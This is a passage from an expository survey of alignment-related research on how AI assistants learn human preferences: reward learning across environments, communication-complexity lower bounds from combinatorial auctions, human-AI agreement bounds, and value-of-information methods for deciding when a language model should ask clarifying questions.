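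Villin and colleagues prove that, after a long enough warm-up, the worst loss across the listed environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent directions of the reward those environments can reveal, not on how many environments there are, though a longer list requires a longer warm-up.

For an environment that isn't on the list, the guarantee has two parts:

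loss ≤ (a term that shrinks with more demonstrations) + (a bias that doesn't)

The bias comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but that no listed environment can reveal. Reducing it takes a better list, because more demonstrations in the same environments can't reveal those aspects. The "any dynamics" guarantee is therefore strong when the list covers everything that will matter later, but may be of little use otherwise.

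Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each assistant saw 100 demonstrations and then acted in 1,000 new environments. Some assistants could draw on ten training environments, which differed from one another either about equally or to varying degrees. Others learned from only one. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100.

| How the assistant learned | Equally different | Unevenly different |
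|---|---|---|
| Choosing environments, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Choosing environments after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking the environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learning a reward in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In these tests, an assistant that learned a reward in one environment did worse than one that copied what it saw. Learning a reward beat imitation only when the assistant had watched the person under several sets of dynamics. Choosing the environments carefully mattered most when some were nearly identical and others differed more, because taking them in turn wastes demonstrations on the near-duplicates. When all the training environments revealed the same information, every method did about equally well.

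In a second test with 100 small mazes, choosing without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. The method often picked mazes in which the person could not reach any goal. These mazes were informative because her aimless wandering showed that she had no preference among the ordinary squares.

The proof therefore seems to require a longer warm-up than necessary. But the simulated demonstrators followed the assumed model of noisy choice exactly, and the assistant had a complete list of features. Villin and colleagues show that if the person departs from the model, the loss grows in proportion to how far her behaviour falls short of the best.

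### New actions

An assistant that becomes more capable usually gains new actions, which is different from its old actions having new effects. Most of the results above, including the rank condition and the guarantee for any dynamics, assume a fixed list of actions.

Suppose the wheelchair gets a third button that also leads to the garden. A reward function that gives 9 for pressing right doesn't specify a reward for pressing the new button. If the software sets the missing reward to zero, the assistant will never press that button, even when the right button leads to the laundry room. A reward of 10 for being in the garden applies whichever button the assistant uses to get there, including the new one. Amin and Singh can define behavioural equivalence over any set of actions because they assign rewards to states, so a new action is only a new way to reach a state that already has a reward.

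If the third button leads to a roof terrace where the woman has never been, neither reward function helps. Even a familiar outcome may not be enough. If a button lets her stay in the hall, she knows the place because she passes through it every day, but she could never stay there before, so her behaviour has not shown whether she would prefer that to the garden. An outcome-based reward helps with a new action only if earlier choices, or some other evidence, have revealed how the action's outcome compares with the alternatives.

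A designer can extend a reward to new actions by describing them with value features, such as noise or effort. If the assistant knows the weights on these features and can work out the features of a new action, it can score that action even if nobody has taken it before. If the action affects something the features don't cover, the assistant again has the problem of a missing feature.

New actions can also let an assistant influence things it previously could not. A traveller's assistant that can only respond to rail strikes does not need to know whether she thinks the strikers should win. If it becomes able to influence the negotiations, her opinion could change which action is best. The assistant could not have learned that opinion from how she travelled during past strikes, however many it observed, because none of her choices could affect who won.

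## Lower bounds on how much must be communicated

An assistant that had to choose all its questions in advance needed 1,023 measurements to pick the best combination of ten yes-or-no features that could interact in any way. Economists and computer scientists working on auction theory have proved that, in the worst case, even the best possible conversation is enormously long. This is true even though an assistant in a conversation can choose each question based on earlier answers, and each answer can make many later questions pointless.

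A *combinatorial auction* sells several items at once and lets people bid on bundles of them. Governments have sold radio licences this way, since a phone company may want a licence for one city much more if it also gets the neighbouring ones. The goal is an *efficient allocation*, the division of the items with the highest total value to the bidders. With m items, a bidder can have a different value for each of 2ᵐ − 1 bundles, which is 7 bundles for three items and 1,048,575 for 20. Nobody can list a million values, so auction designers try to find the efficient allocation by asking each bidder about only a few bundles.

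### Counting the bits in a conversation

*Communication complexity* is the study of how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem when each holds part of the information. It assumes that everyone is honest and can calculate without limit, so only the bits exchanged are counted.

Suppose Ann and Ben want to give a painting to whichever of them values it more, and each values it at 0, 1, 2 or 3. Ann can send her value in two bits, and Ben can reply with the winner in one more. We can test whether a single bit could be enough by looking at the four cases in which their values are equal, so that either may have the painting.

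Suppose the conversation went the same way when both values were 1 as when both were 2, and Ann got the painting each time. Each person's messages depend only on their own value and what they have heard, so the conversation would also go the same way if Ann's value were 1 and Ben's were 2. Ann would then get a painting that Ben values more. If Ben got the painting in both ties instead, he would also get it when Ann's value was 2 and his was 1, although Ann values it more. The same argument works for any two of the four ties, so the four ties need four different conversations, and one bit allows only two.

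A collection of cases like these four ties is a *fooling set*. It gives a lower bound for every possible procedure, including ones nobody has invented. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (Roughgarden, 2015) points out that this generality is also why such bounds can be so hard to prove.

### A price for every bundle

*The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) applies this method to auctions with many items. It first proves that any conversation that finds an efficient allocation must also reveal *supporting prices*. At these prices, each bidder likes the bundle they receive at least as much as any other, and the seller could not raise more money by dividing the items differently.

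Suppose Ann values a table at 60, a set of chairs at 20, and both together at 100. Ben values the table at 30, the chairs at 50, and both at 70. The best division gives Ann the table and Ben the chairs, for a total of 110. Prices of 40 for the table and 45 for the chairs support this division, because at those prices Ann would choose to buy only the table and Ben only the chairs.

Now suppose Ann values the table and chairs at 100 together but has no use for either alone, while Ben would pay 60 for either and nothing extra for both. Ann should get both, but separate prices for the table and the chairs cannot produce this result. Each price would have to be at least 60 to keep Ben from buying, so Ann would have to pay at least 120 for a pair worth 100 to her. The pair needs its own price, and the prices may have to differ between Ann and Ben.

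The conversation must reveal such prices because an outsider who heard all of it could calculate them. For each bundle, the outsider can work out the largest amount by which Ann might value it above the bundle she received, given everything she has told Ben. If each bundle's price is set to the price of her own bundle plus this amount, Ann has no reason to switch. Ben's prices come from his messages in the same way. The seller cannot gain from another division either. After the conversation, Ann's and Ben's remaining possible values can occur in any combination, including the one where both most want to switch. The chosen allocation must be efficient even then, so no other division can have a higher total price.

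Segal (2007), in *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets*, extends this result beyond auctions. For a large class of rules for choosing on behalf of several people, checking an option reveals the least information when each person is given a set of alternatives and confirms that the option is the best in it.

Without restrictions on what bidders may want, these prices take as long to communicate as one bidder's complete preferences. For two bidders, the argument about the painting is enough to show this. Write v(S) for Ann's value for bundle S, and v(all) for her value for everything. Give Ben the matching valuation

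ṽ(S) = v(all) − v(all items except S)

so that Ben values each bundle at exactly what Ann would lose by giving it up. Every division of the items then has the same total value, and any of them is efficient.

Suppose that two different valuations for Ann, v and w, led to the same conversation when Ben had the matching valuation, and that Ann received bundle A both times. As with the painting, the conversation would go the same way if Ann had v and Ben had the match for w. For A to be the right bundle for her then, every bundle S must satisfy

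v(S) − w(S) ≤ v(A) − w(A)

and exchanging v and w gives the reverse inequality. The difference between v and w must therefore be the same for every bundle. It is zero for the empty bundle, so v and w are the same valuation after all, which is a contradiction.

Each of Ann's possible valuations must therefore lead to a different conversation. With 20 items and no restriction on preferences, the two bidders have to exchange the equivalent of 1,048,575 exact numbers. Ann could describe her values completely with that many numbers, and Ben could then pick the best division himself. In the worst case, adapting each question to the earlier answers saves essentially no communication.

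Even checking a correct guess takes this much communication. Suppose an adviser who knows every bidder's values announces the best division and offers a proof, which each bidder accepts or rejects based only on their own values. Nisan and Segal show that the proof must contain a full set of supporting prices, so it requires just as much communication.

### Settling for more than half

Giving every item to whichever of two bidders values the whole lot more guarantees at least half of the best possible total value and requires very little communication. Any guarantee above one half requires at least as many bits as there are bundles containing exactly half the items. For 20 items, that is 184,756 bits, or about two hours of continuous typing at 200 keystrokes a minute. For 40 items, Nisan and Segal estimate that the typing would take 164 years.

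The hard cases behind this bound use only the values 0 and 1. Every bundle of fewer than ten of the 20 items is worth 0, every bundle of more than ten is worth 1, and each of the 184,756 bundles of exactly ten may be worth either. Any mistake in dividing the items therefore leaves the total value at least 1 below the best possible. Since the best total is at most 2, a mistake achieves at most half of it, so guaranteeing more than half requires avoiding mistakes altogether. By the same fooling-set argument, the bidders must communicate at least one bit for each of the ten-item bundles.

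With N bidders, selling all the items as one lot guarantees 1/N of the highest possible total value. Guaranteeing a larger share requires communicating exponentially many bits if N is well below the square root of the number of items.

These are worst-case results, and a typical auction might need much less communication. But Nisan and Segal construct probability distributions over bidders' values for which doing better than selling everything as a single lot takes exponential communication even on average. They don't claim that the distributions are realistic.

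### Preferences that take less time to communicate

Bidders may need to communicate far less if everyone knows beforehand that their preferences are of a simpler kind. In the table, "short" means that the number of bits grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of items and bidders. The shares in the last four rows are guaranteed for any number of bidders and come from a survey of known results in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025).

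| Kind of preference | What it means | Share of the best total that short communication can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | A bundle is worth the sum of its items | All of it |
| Gross substitutes | A higher price for one item never makes the bidder drop another | All of it, to any chosen precision |
| Submodular | An item adds less value the more the bidder already has | Somewhere between 63% and 82% |
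| XOS | A bundle is worth the highest of several additive scores | 63% |
| Subadditive | Two bundles are never worth more together than separately | 50% |
| General | Extra items never make a bundle worse | Roughly 1/√m |

Additive preferences are the weighted sums from the linear theorem, with one weight per item. For 20 items, 20 numbers are enough, and Nisan and Segal prove that no method always works with fewer.

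With gross substitutes, one price per item can support an efficient allocation, so the auctioneer only has to find the right 20 prices. One way is to start low and raise the price of whatever too many people want. Nisan and Segal describe a faster search, in which the auctioneer announces a price for every item and a target benefit for each bidder, then asks each bidder whether any bundle would give them more than their target at those prices. Each answer rules out some of the remaining prices and targets. The number of rounds grows only with the number of digits of precision, while a rising-price auction needs ten times as many price steps for each extra digit.

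A question such as "What would you buy at these prices?" is a *demand query*. The bidder may privately compare a million bundles to answer it, so the answer is often much more useful than the value of a single bundle. But the answer only names a bundle, which takes 20 bits for 20 items. By Nisan and Segal's bound, two bidders with unrestricted preferences would have to answer at least 9,238 such questions to guarantee more than half the best total. Demand queries do work well when prices per item can support a good allocation.

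Submodular preferences rule out pairs like Ann's table and chairs that are worth more together. Even with this restriction, guaranteeing more than 97.5% of the best total with 20 items takes at least 184,755 bits. A much simpler method guarantees half of the best total. The auctioneer offers the items one at a time, each bidder announces how much value the item would add to what they already have, and the highest bidder gets it. Two bidders would announce 40 numbers in total.

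Accepting a slightly worse result hardly shortens the conversation for some kinds of preference, but it can shorten it greatly when the items are identical. Suppose an auctioneer has 1,000 identical items and two bidders, and each bidder's value for the whole lot is known to within a factor of two. Finding an exactly efficient division can require communicating 1,000 numbers. About 400 bits are enough to come within 10% of it, because each bidder can round their values and report only the quantities at which the rounded value goes up.

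### When a simple wish makes the problem harder

Some bidders are *succinct*, meaning that they can describe all their preferences briefly. The simplest kind wants one particular bundle and nothing else. Qiu and colleagues prove that adding succinct bidders to an auction can lower the share that short communication can guarantee, even though these bidders can just tell the auctioneer what they want. The share falls from one half to one third when there are many subadditive bidders, and from 63% to one half for XOS bidders.

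Their construction for XOS bidders resembles a building where several theatre companies each have their own rehearsal room. Each company has a long private list of sets of days that would suit it. If the companies are the only users, each can have its room every day. Now suppose that for every day there is also somebody who wants to hire the whole building. These people have simple preferences, but each needs every room free on the same day.

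The best plan is to find a small set of days that is on every company's list, let the companies rehearse then, and hire out the building on the other days. But the lists can be exponentially long, and finding a set common to all of them can take exponentially many bits of communication. If the manager stops searching and lets the companies rehearse on many different days, most of the hires fall through. Wishes that take one sentence to state have therefore greatly increased how much the manager must learn about what everybody else wants.

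### One principal and one assistant

Nisan and Segal's theorem covers any choice involving two parties whose private values are added together. They don't discuss assistants, but we can derive a version for one principal from their theorem. Suppose the owner of a small business could hand any of 20 jobs to an assistant. A set of jobs S is worth v(S) to her and uses money, staff time and other resources worth c(S). The best set maximizes v(S) − c(S).

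If she knows what every set costs, she can work out the best one herself and name it in 20 bits, one per job. This is the earlier log₂ bound, and the assistant learns almost nothing about her values. Similarly, Qiu and colleagues point out that in an auction, a single XOS bidder can find the best allocation alone after hearing what all the succinct bidders want.

If only the assistant knows the costs, the problem is the same as an auction with two bidders. The owner "buys" the jobs that the assistant does, and the assistant "keeps" the ones that it doesn't do, which are worth the cost they save:

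u(jobs not done) = c(all) − c(S)

Adding the owner's value gives v(S) − c(S) + c(all). Since c(all) is the same for every set of jobs, the set with the highest total also has the highest net benefit, v(S) − c(S). If the owner's values and the assistant's costs are both unrestricted, the owner and assistant must exchange the equivalent of 1,048,575 numbers to be sure of finding that set.

Approximation helps the owner even less than it helps in the auction. Selling everything as one lot guaranteed half the total, but the equivalent here is having the assistant do all the jobs or none, and she may gain nothing either way. Suppose all values and costs are 0 or 1, as in the hard auctions, and two different valuations lead to the same conversation when the costs equal the values. The conversation would also be the same if one valuation gave the values and the other gave the costs, whichever way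 round, so the assistant would choose the same set of jobs in both cases. A set that gained her 1 in one case would lose her 1 in the other. Guaranteeing even 1% of the best net benefit therefore takes 184,756 bits.

The bound holds even without conflicting interests, because the theorem assumes that both parties report truthfully and want the highest total. It therefore applies even to an assistant perfectly aligned with the owner's intentions. An assistant that predicts people very well may guess the best set without asking her anything, but in the worst cases neither of them could confirm the guess without the long exchange.

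The exponential lower bound assumes that neither side has a short description of what it knows. If the assistant charges a fixed fee for each job, it can send her 20 fees and she can reply with 20 bits, provided she can search through a million sets of jobs. If her values depend on ten known features of the outcome, she can send ten weights and leave the search to the assistant.

In the hard cases, which are also very unusual, every set of jobs is worth almost exactly what it costs, so the smallest difference can decide the choice. Prices support a choice only if the price difference between the chosen set and each alternative lies between the extra value to the owner and the extra cost to the assistant. When most alternatives cost far more than they are worth, that range is wide, and a crude price list may be enough.

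The hard valuations also let the value of each of the 184,756 sets of ten jobs vary independently of the others. A business owner who wants invoicing and debt collection done together will probably want that whatever happens to the other 18 jobs. Most of her values for larger sets then follow from a few such preferences. A person probably could not hold 184,756 unrelated opinions about which jobs to delegate, although she could easily have enough interacting concerns to make 20 separate weights inadequate.

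A more capable assistant could make the exchange longer in two ways. It could do more jobs, and each extra job nearly doubles the bound. The twenty-first, for example, raises it from 184,756 bits to 352,716. It could also be the only one who understands what its plans involve. A travel agent can put a price on each ticket, but an assistant that reorganises a company may produce side effects that depend on the whole combination of changes and have no short description the owner could follow. The assistant then can't simply tell her what the side effects are, and the amount that must be communicated depends on how compactly she can describe her values.

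### Agreeing on every objective

A different lower bound comes from asking when people and AI systems will agree. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) considers N agents, some human and some artificial, with M tasks. Each task has D possible states of the world and an objective that scores each state between 0 and 1. The agents begin with different information and possibly different prior beliefs. They take turns announcing the score they expect, and update their beliefs after each message. They agree when, for every task, any two agents' expected scores are within ε of each other with probability greater than 1 − δ.

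Nayebi proves that perfectly rational agents can reach agreement with a number of messages of the order of

M N² D + M³ N⁷ / (ε² δ²)

For two agents and one task this reduces to D + 1/(ε²δ²), apart from constant factors.

The first term arises because the agents may start from different prior beliefs. In 2005 Scott Aaronson showed that agents with a common prior can agree after a number of messages that doesn't depend on D. As long as two such agents disagree noticeably, some message will surprise one of them and shift its expectation. The expectations behave like a random walk between 0 and 1, which can make only a limited number of large moves before it settles. Without a common prior, Nayebi's agents first exchange enough messages to construct one, which can take a number of messages proportional to D.

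If ε and δ are both 0.1 and constant factors are ignored, two agents with a common prior need at most about 10,000 messages, whether the task has ten states or a million. With different priors and a million states, they need at most about 1,010,000. These are upper bounds, so another method might need far fewer messages.

The lower bound that holds for every possible method is of the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

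bits in the worst case. It doesn't contain D. Nayebi can prove that D matters only for narrower classes of methods, such as one in which agents build a common prior in a particular way and no single bit may change their beliefs too sharply. The bound does grow in proportion to M, however, and Nayebi concludes that trying to encode all human values is intractable and that developers should look for a small set of values that people can agree on.

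The required number of bits grows in proportion to M, the number of objectives, which is much slower than the exponential growth in the auction theorem. By this measure, a list of several hundred values would still be quite manageable. The communication becomes exponential only if the number of separate objectives is itself exponential, for example because every state of a large task needs its own objective. The theorem takes M as given and doesn't show that human values require that many objectives.

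Limits on computation are a more serious obstacle in this model. Nayebi also analyses agents that must estimate expectations from samples instead of calculating them exactly. Even with a common prior, one task and very loose standards of agreement, two such agents could need more steps than there are atoms in the universe. That figure is again an upper bound for one procedure, but rare events cause a difficulty that no procedure of this kind can avoid. If two agents' beliefs differ only about something with a one-in-a-million chance, they may need around a million samples to discover that they disagree. An assistant could therefore seem to share its principal's expectations until a situation arises in which a disaster is possible.

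The main objection to using these bounds here is that an assistant can choose well without agreeing with the person about everything. In the earlier example where the train was worth only 1, a traveller and her assistant could disagree widely about how bad emissions are and still both prefer the flight. Close agreement on every option does guarantee a good choice. If the assistant's estimate of each option's value is within ε of hers, the option it picks is at most 2ε worse than the best one by her estimate. But most of that agreement concerns options that neither of them would ever choose.

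Nayebi accepts that agreement on full expectations isn't always required, and notes that the framework can also cover agreement on the best action. The objective then becomes whether a given action is the best one, and M counts the questions the agents must settle to choose, rather than the things people value. For the business owner, there could be 20 objectives, one for whether each job belongs in the best set. With ε at 0.1, the lower bound would be only a few hundred bits, again ignoring constant factors. The auction argument shows that an assistant that must always choose well for her can need 184,756 bits. So the number of objectives can overstate how much an assistant has to learn when most of them don't affect the choice, and greatly understate it when the answer to each question depends on how all the jobs fit together.

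## Simulations of assistants that ask only what changes the decision

In a simulation, researchers can count the questions an assistant asks before it chooses well, then measure how much about the person it still doesn't know. Both figures matter because an assistant that must learn most of someone's reward function before choosing well saves them little effort.

### Asking where the possible loss is largest

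Regan and Boutilier tested an assistant that knows only a range for each reward r(s,a) in a Markov decision process. As before, f(s,a) is how often a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The largest regret that policy f could have is

max over r and g of Σ r(s,a) × [g(s,a) − f(s,a)]

where r is any reward function within the ranges and g is any rival policy. The assistant picks the policy for which this maximum is smallest. If the maximum is zero, that policy is best for every reward function that is still possible, and the assistant can stop asking.

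The assistant asks *bound queries*, such as "Is this worth at least 7 to you?" People find such numbers hard to judge, but the assistant can rephrase the question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. It always asks about the midpoint of a range, so each answer halves that range.

The assistant still has to decide which range to halve. It could pick the widest, or it could use Regan and Boutilier's alternative, which multiplies the width of each range by how often the action occurs under f or under the worst-case rival g, whichever is greater, and picks the largest product. Suppose a traveller might value a night in a hostel at anything from 0 to 20, and a morning flight at anything from 4 to 10. If the assistant's plan includes the flight once, and neither its plan nor the rival includes a hostel, the hostel scores 20 × 0 = 0 and the flight scores 6 × 1 = 6. The assistant therefore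 asks about the flight, even though the hostel's range is much wider.

Regan and Boutilier tried both rules on 20 random problems, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. With their rule, the assistant reached a maximum regret of zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, when the ranges of possible rewards still had 67.8% of their original total width. It never asked about most of the rewards, but asked about a few as many as eight times. Asking about the reward with the widest range cut the total width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly, so the assistant made worse choices even though it learned more about the rewards.

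With ten states and five actions in each, there are about 9.8 million fixed policies, and 24 bits are enough to identify one. The assistant needed more than 24 yes-or-no answers, partly because each question could be about only one reward. It usually found a near-optimal policy within 50 questions and needed the rest to prove that no other policy could be much better.

The second test was a computer system with 900 state-action pairs that divides three units of capacity between two servers as demand changes. An assistant that minimised its largest regret reduced regret almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered 12% of the pairs. An assistant that maximised its worst-case reward instead asked questions covering 68% of them.

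These results depend on users answering correctly. If the morning flight is worth 6 to the traveller and she mistakenly says it is worth at least 7, the assistant permanently rules out values below 7. It could then calculate a maximum regret of zero for a plan that is bad for her. The simulated users never made this mistake, and Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work.

### How many policies could be best

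Minimax regret is slow to compute, so in 2010 Regan and Boutilier looked for a way to narrow the search. The worst-case rival is always a *nondominated* policy, one that is optimal for at least one possible reward function. These policies are the reachable optima of the linear theorem. In *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, Oh and Kim (2012) found a faster way to list them and counted them in random problems with five actions per state.

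| States | Dimensions in which the reward could vary | Average number of nondominated policies |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 30.5 |
| 32 | 3 | 716.4 |
| 64 | 3 | 1,252.2 |
| 64 | 4 | 10,696.8 |

In these problems, doubling the number of states from 32 to 64 nearly doubled the number of policies that could be best. Adding a fourth dimension to the reward, meaning one more thing to care about, multiplied that number by more than eight. However, the table allows only one comparison of each kind.

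The number of policies grew about 350-fold from the first row to the last, but the number of bits needed to name one rose only from about 5 to about 13. Four measurements would be enough even in the last row, by the linear theorem, though they would have to be more precise.

Most of these policies also had little effect on the worst possible loss. In the largest problems, Regan and Boutilier's algorithm had found only about 72 of the 10,697 policies when its estimate of minimax regret came within 5% of the true figure.

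### Telling the leading plans apart

Regan and Boutilier's rule can still waste questions. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. It has time for only four steps, and two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. If the robot were equally unsure about every food, Regan and Boutilier's rule would give the cherry as high a score as the apple, because the score depends on how often each plan collects a food and not on whether the plans differ in that respect.

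Lindner and colleagues' method looks at the difference. The assistant draws several reward functions from its current belief and works out a good policy for each. Among these candidates, it finds the two policies whose difference in total reward it is least sure about, and asks the question that should reveal most about that difference:

(π₁, π₂) = the pair with the largest H( G(π) − G(π′) )

next question = the q with the largest I( G(π₁) − G(π₂) ; answer to q )

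G(π) is the total reward that policy π would earn, H is entropy, and I is the expected number of bits that the answer gives about the difference. Lindner and colleagues considered asking whichever question would best identify the optimal policy, but that requires a probability for every policy and could waste questions on distinguishing between policies that are almost equally good.

The savings were large when many possible questions were irrelevant to the task. In one test, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a simulated expert rated short clips of movement. The table shows the regret after 20 ratings for two kinds of robot.

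| How the assistant chose clips | Swimming robot | Ant-like robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| To learn most about the reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| To separate the leading policies | 2.4 | 2.2 |

An assistant that tried to learn as much as possible about the reward function did no better than one that chose clips at random, because it asked about the whole corridor, including parts that didn't matter for improving its policy. The new method produced much better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function overall. It took about 40 hours to run, compared with two or three for the other methods.

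The advantage was small in a driving simulator. On standard robot-movement tasks, where the assistant learned from 1,400 comparisons of clips, it learned faster on average with this method than with random questions, but did worse on a few tasks.

Lindner and colleagues warn that their method may not be the best way to learn a reward function for use in other environments. The robot never asks about the pear, so if someone later opens a path to it, the robot won't have learned whether to go there.

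### Questions for choices that come later

An assistant can prepare for later choices by asking about options that are not best now. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her best flight today is a $7 non-stop one. She adjusts her software's reward function until it picks that flight, without noticing that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Next time, the software books an overnight flight that she doesn't want.

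The assistant designed by Mindermann and colleagues asks a traveler to choose between two reward functions, one that would select a $6 overnight flight and one that would select an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her best option today, but her answer shows that she would pay extra to avoid flying at night. In simulated tests, asking a few small questions like this led to better choices in new situations than asking once for the best reward function out of thousands. However, the assistant chooses questions by how much they reveal about the whole reward function, so it may also ask about things that will never affect a decision.

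In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) let the designer specify what the reward function must get right. The assistant chooses the question Q that maximises

E over answers of [ E of f(R, R′) ]

where R and R′ are two reward functions that the assistant might believe in after hearing the answer, and f measures how well they agree. If f compares only how they rank a set of journeys, two functions that produce the same ranking count as the same, however much their weights differ. Once all the remaining candidates agree in this sense, further questions have no value.

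This approach uses behavioural equivalence to choose questions, but the equivalence only has to hold in situations where the assistant will work. Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f. The first checks whether two reward functions predict the same answers to comparisons, the second whether they are the same apart from shaping, and the third whether they give similar relative scores to a set of example behaviours. In every test, they compared these versions with a method that tries to learn as much as possible about the weights.

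In the synthetic test, the assistant had to learn 15 weights. It asked about options from one environment but would use the weights in another, where ten of the features followed a different pattern. Ellis and colleagues tried two versions of the new method in this test, and both clearly beat the older one.

In another simulation, a robot arm had to learn where to hold a spoon for a patient. The assistant asked its questions using one model of arm, but the reward it learned was for a different model. All three new versions matched the true reward better than the older method did on every measure.

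The language test used comments from two Reddit forums, one where people ask vets questions and one where they ask philosophers. The assistant asked for comparisons of comments from the vet forum and then had to judge comments from the philosophy forum. The new method again did better, and Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85% across the three tests.

The researchers used real Reddit comments but simulated the readers' answers from 50 randomly generated sets of weights on features such as readability, sentiment and relevance. They measured how closely the learned reward agreed with the true one, rather than how much a person would lose from the assistant's choices. The method also needs examples from the new setting, so it can prepare an assistant for a known change but not for an unforeseen one.

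### Language models that decide whether to ask

Language models don't reliably ask the right number of questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models that were only prompted to clarify either asked about every request or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information. In *LHAW* (2026), a test using long tasks with details left out, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked too little in 31%.

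Two studies from 2026 have the model calculate the value of a question instead. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model assign a probability to each thing the user might want, predict the answers to each possible question, and estimate how much asking it would improve the final choice. The model asks the best question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

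Dong and colleagues tested their rule for when to ask questions with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. They compared it with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide for itself, and asking until the model reached a set level of confidence. They report that their rule matched or beat the best of these alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they tuned the alternatives for each task and the rule needed no tuning.

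In one set of tests, Gemini had to identify either an animal from 100 possibilities, for a reward of 1, or a disease from 15, for a reward of 10. The scores below combine both tasks and subtract a penalty for the questions asked.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
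| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (ask nothing) |

In the last row, the assistant that followed this rule did worse than one that asked nothing. With accurate probabilities, the rule should never do worse on average. The model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) have the model write its own questions. It proposes several interpretations of a request, simulates how a user who meant each one would reply, and compares asking with acting immediately. One test uses ambiguous factual questions and a simulated user who has a particular meaning in mind. Another language model scores the final answer from 0 to 1. These results are for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B,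 when the conversation ended with its first answer.

| Method | Average number of questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 |
| Value of information, low budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| Information gain, low budget | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| Ordinary prompting | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| Value of information, high budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Information gain, high budget | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Majority vote over 20 attempts | 5.6 | 0.564 |

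The information-gain method makes similar calculations but tries to reduce uncertainty about what the user means, whether or not this improves the answer. It asked many more questions at the high budget and still scored lower. For this model, the main benefit of calculating the value of information was fewer questions. The answers were only slightly better than with ordinary prompting, and the majority vote did slightly better still but used more computation.

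When the user could correct a wrong answer, the value-of-information assistant asked fewer questions and relied on corrections instead. It was the only assistant to reduce the total number of questions and corrections. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also gave a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, different amounts of time to reason. Above the lowest levels, it asked very few questions, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to work on its answer rather than to check whether it had understood the request.

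The reduction in questions was larger in a simulated kitchen, where an assistant cooks for users with unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. With Llama 3.1 70B and no examples of other users, the value-of-information method satisfied about half of the preferences, almost as many as an assistant that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions. Examples of other people's preferences raised the share for new users from 49.5% to 56%. A model trained to ask questions in this kitchen satisfied about 44% and asked five times as many questions. Every method left more than 40% of the preferences unsatisfied.

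### Users who know the answer

A question with a high calculated value is useless if the person can't answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, therefore considers both how much a missing detail affects success and whether a typical user would know it. The other simulations largely assume that users know what they want and report it truthfully. Ellis and colleagues add some noise, but about 95% of their simulated answers still match the true reward. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their method still worked with an inattentive simulated user. Human annotators agreed with the study's usual simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. The researchers call testing with real users an important next step.

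The assistants are also given a lot of help with what to ask about. Regan and Boutilier's assistant has a complete list of rewards to consider, and the one in Ellis and colleagues' synthetic test is given all 15 features. A language model that proposes its own interpretations doesn't need such a list, but it can calculate the value of a question only from the interpretations it has generated. Suppose it generates five reasons why a person might want a light dinner, and the same soup is best for all five. It will calculate that asking has no value, even if the person is fasting until sunset, which none of the five reasons covers.

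The sets of options are also mostly small or fixed. Dong and colleagues' assistant chooses among three flights or 15 diseases, and the kitchen has just over 230 objects. Oh and Kim varied the size of their problems but counted policies rather than questions. None of these studies gave the same person a series of assistants with more and more options and measured how many extra questions each one needed.

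## Experiments with assistants that infer little or nothing about the goal

The assistants in the last section learned what people wanted by asking questions. Some assistants instead watch what a person does and join in, and others don't try to learn her goal at all.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

Laidlaw and colleagues set an assistance game in a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house in a grid of 1,100 cells, but only the person can see the blueprint. Placing or removing a block earns one point if it brings the building closer to the blueprint and loses one point if it takes the building further away.

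There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier experiments. Specifying one blueprint would take about 1,330 bits if all were equally likely, but real houses are much more predictable, so they would take far fewer bits on average.

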